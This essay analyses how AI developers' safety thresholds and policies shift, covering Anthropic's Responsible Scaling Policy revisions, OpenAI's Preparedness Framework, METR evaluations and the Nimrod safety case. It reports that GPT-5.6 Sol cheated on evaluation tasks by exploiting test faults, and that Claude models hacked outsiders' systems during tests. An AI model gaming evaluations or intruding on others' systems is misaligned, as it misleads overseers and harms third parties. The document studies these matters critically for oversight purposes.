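Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the models' behaviour. Suppose two of these would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time and the other two 50%. If they fail independently, all four miss it in 0.3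 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2%, of cases. If they tend to miss the same models, the figure could be as high as 30%.

The argument from earlier models resembles the one Feynman criticised. It is reasonable as one of four arguments, but it weakens the more a new model differs from the old ones. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### The Nimrod safety case

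A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The safety case BAE Systems had completed for the aircraft less than two years earlier should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet the work passed as complete. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", so that writers would look for what could go wrong. A new name is unlikely to change much, but a reviewer can count the hazards still open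 and check whether that number falls because somebody investigated them or just reclassified them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Laboratories also change their general rules for judging models. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's public log of changes lists nine versions by July 2026.

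| Date | Change | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Six months between rounds of testing instead of three | The test |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The threshold |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The required safeguards |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite as version 3.0 | Acceptable risk, among other things |
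| May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | The threshold |

The first change followed a breach, in which Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It explained that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but a model can also improve much more in six months than in three. The May 2025 change exempted some insiders from a security standard that Anthropic put into effect later that month. Anthropic logged this as a minor revision and gave no sign that insiders had become less dangerous, so it had changed the standard without any change in the risk.

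Version 3.0 went much further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements by itself.

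Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases despite the uncertainty.

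Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defends the end of the company's unconditional commitment as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Ending the commitment changes what counts as acceptable risk. Suppose the limit for a model is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and a laboratory's model poses 2 in 1,000. The model fails under an absolute limit, but if the laboratory may compare itself with others, the same model could pass once a competitor releases one that poses 5 in 1,000. The standard would then loosen whenever the industry became more dangerous, even if its text stayed the same.

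Anthropic has adopted some protections against this. If it relies mainly on such a comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, must approve the decision. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay development until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses that lead.

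The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises that people had relied on. A second post adds that Anthropic can alter the new text at any time and that the test is now a "strong argument", so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. On the other side, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who helped to develop the idea in 2023, says that an original aim of such policies was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. A goal that a company can revise may not achieve this, though a promise that it cannot keep will not do so for long.

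Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The article also notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company chose to make this real sacrifice even though its old commitment was no longer in place. With a fixed commitment, outsiders could tell beforehand what would trigger a pause, and this pause does not restore that.

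### When research speeds up

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. One of the two ways to meet it is for the rate of progress to double for reasons that plausibly include automation. Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If training normally becomes 9 times as effective in a year, it would become 81 times as effective at the doubled rate.

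The baseline has changed since version 3.0, which referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 requires progress twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year until 2024, then by 14 a year because of larger budgets, and now rises by 24. Progress is now 2.4 times as fast as the old baseline, which meets the speed condition, but only 1.7 times as fast as the 14-point rate, which does not. The newer baseline better isolates the effect of AI, but it makes the condition harder to meet.

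*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how quickly Anthropic's judgement changed under this wording. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

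METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted August report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

METR then spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so honest reviewers could place Anthropic on either side of it. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Including recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra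 of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed.

The written threshold appears to have stayed the same between August and November, but the evidence had grown, and Anthropic had used the part of the rule that lets it act on expectations. This is sensible when measurements lag behind research, because a laboratory that waits for proof may learn of an acceleration only after it has happened. However, a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts and much of METR's analysis. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

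### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as "very low", and the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as "low". The rating may have risen because the newer model is more dangerous, because Anthropic learned something that applied to both models, or because it began to use the words differently.

A policy revision is an unlikely explanation, because version 3.4 took effect before both releases. However, the policy asks for an overall risk assessment without setting a scale, so the assessors' idea of "low" could have shifted on its own. The evidence had also changed, since it emerged over the summer that Claude models had hacked outsiders' systems during tests. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists among critics' complaints a letter in which the company told Congress that these incidents were best understood as the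 result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. An assessor who accepts the misconfiguration explanation has far less reason to change a rating than one who rejects it. The same post reports that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic could investigate further by rating Opus 5 again, first on July's evidence alone and then with the evidence gathered since. If the September assessors rated it "low" on July's evidence, their standard had become stricter. If they rated it "low" only after adding the newer evidence, that evidence explained the change. If they rated it "very low" both times, the difference came from the models.

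### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded four kinds of risk from low to critical. The second version, from April 2025, kept only two levels, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion, so a model that became much more persuasive would no longer reach a higher level. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. The second version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

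The framework's hardest test was a model called Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did. The evidence changed the result to one that was more burdensome for OpenAI, because Critical models require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter restrictions on research systems and a pause in the company's largest planned training run of one kind. These changes made the practice stricter, although rewriting a rule just as a model approaches its limit invites suspicion.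 The clearest way to judge the new framework will be to apply both the old and new versions to Astra.

OpenAI has also extended safety cases to model training, which it discussed in a text published in September. If a model can already do harm during training, a first safety case at deployment comes too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before employees start using a research model and another before the model is released to outsiders. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it knows less about how the model will behave. Later it relies more on the model's own behaviour. Each model therefore goes through several reviews based on different arguments, and passing one is poor evidence that it will pass the next. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which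 leaves open how often it does.

### One model, three time horizons

A scoring rule can matter more than the wording of a threshold. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task.

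| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

To see why the figures differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the four tasks are left out. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first count, well within it under the second, and exactly at it under the third.

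METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The low figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly. The high figure credits the model with work it did not do. METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

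Keeping the rule fixed does not fully solve the problem for later rounds. If the next model is equally capable but cheats less, and honestly solves some of the tasks its predecessor cheated on, its horizon will rise under METR's standard rule, and a laboratory could mistake better behaviour for greater capability. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

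### Fixing the rules before the test

A laboratory can write down the threshold, the test, the scoring rule and the consequence of failing before it sees any results, so that it has to make any later changes openly. This is hard to do several models ahead, because nobody knows what the right test will be. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023, when models were essentially chat interfaces, and it still says that it cannot specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Fixing the rules for one model at a time is more realistic. This prevents a laboratory from adjusting them after a disappointing result, but the laboratory could still loosen them a little before each new model.

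Readers can see that slower movement in a public log. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, and its August report has a section on what changed since the previous one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording of past goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal of matching its outside testers at finding weaknesses in certain safeguards by January 2027. It declared the goal met in October. The company graded itself, but readers can check its claim against the original text. A log of texts does not record changes in how people interpret them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, only a new sentence in a filing for investors.

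Laboratories can also judge an old safety case by the new rules and a new case by the old ones, as in a bridge study. If this year's model passes only under the new rules, the laboratory has to defend the rule change. The comparison requires no dangerous details that the laboratory doesn't already have, and the laboratory could publish the verdicts even where it has to withhold the evidence.

### Outside reviewers and audits

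People inside a company may not notice its standards drifting because their own expectations drift too. Feynman found that standards had not drifted in one part of the Shuttle programme, the checking of flight software. The checking team worked separately from the programmers, tested the software as a critical customer would, and treated any error it found as serious.

Outside reviewers can do similar work, and those who stay for several rounds remember what the company argued last time. METR could criticise Anthropic's August report and then examine the same question in more depth because it had seen the private version. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company and give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over the choice of reviewer, but they don't require anyone to serve more than once. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company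 has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. They will probably see more than a reviewer who receives a finished report.

Long-serving reviewers can become more lenient with practice, and those who work beside a company's staff may come to share its assumptions. They may also need the company's permission to publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. As with expert panels, replacing a few reviewers at a time is a reasonable compromise.

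From 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. The act resembles laws in California and New York, but DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the prominent exception. Developers must also review their safety frameworks at least annually and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the act also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

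The audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it may miss one that loosens the framework, publishes a justification and then complies with the looser version. Much will depend on which document the auditors use. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, and parts of the Preparedness Framework go beyond what is legally required. An auditor who checks only legal compliance could approve a company that had abandoned its stricter voluntary rules.

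Shared thresholds would make it harder for any one laboratory to move its own. OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. But it also wants regular revisions to the limits on how far AI may surpass people, as safety and human abilities improve. Whoever sets those limits will face the same choice as NASA's reviewers each time a system comes close to one. If the whole industry moves its standard together, no competitor will have a stricter one for comparison.
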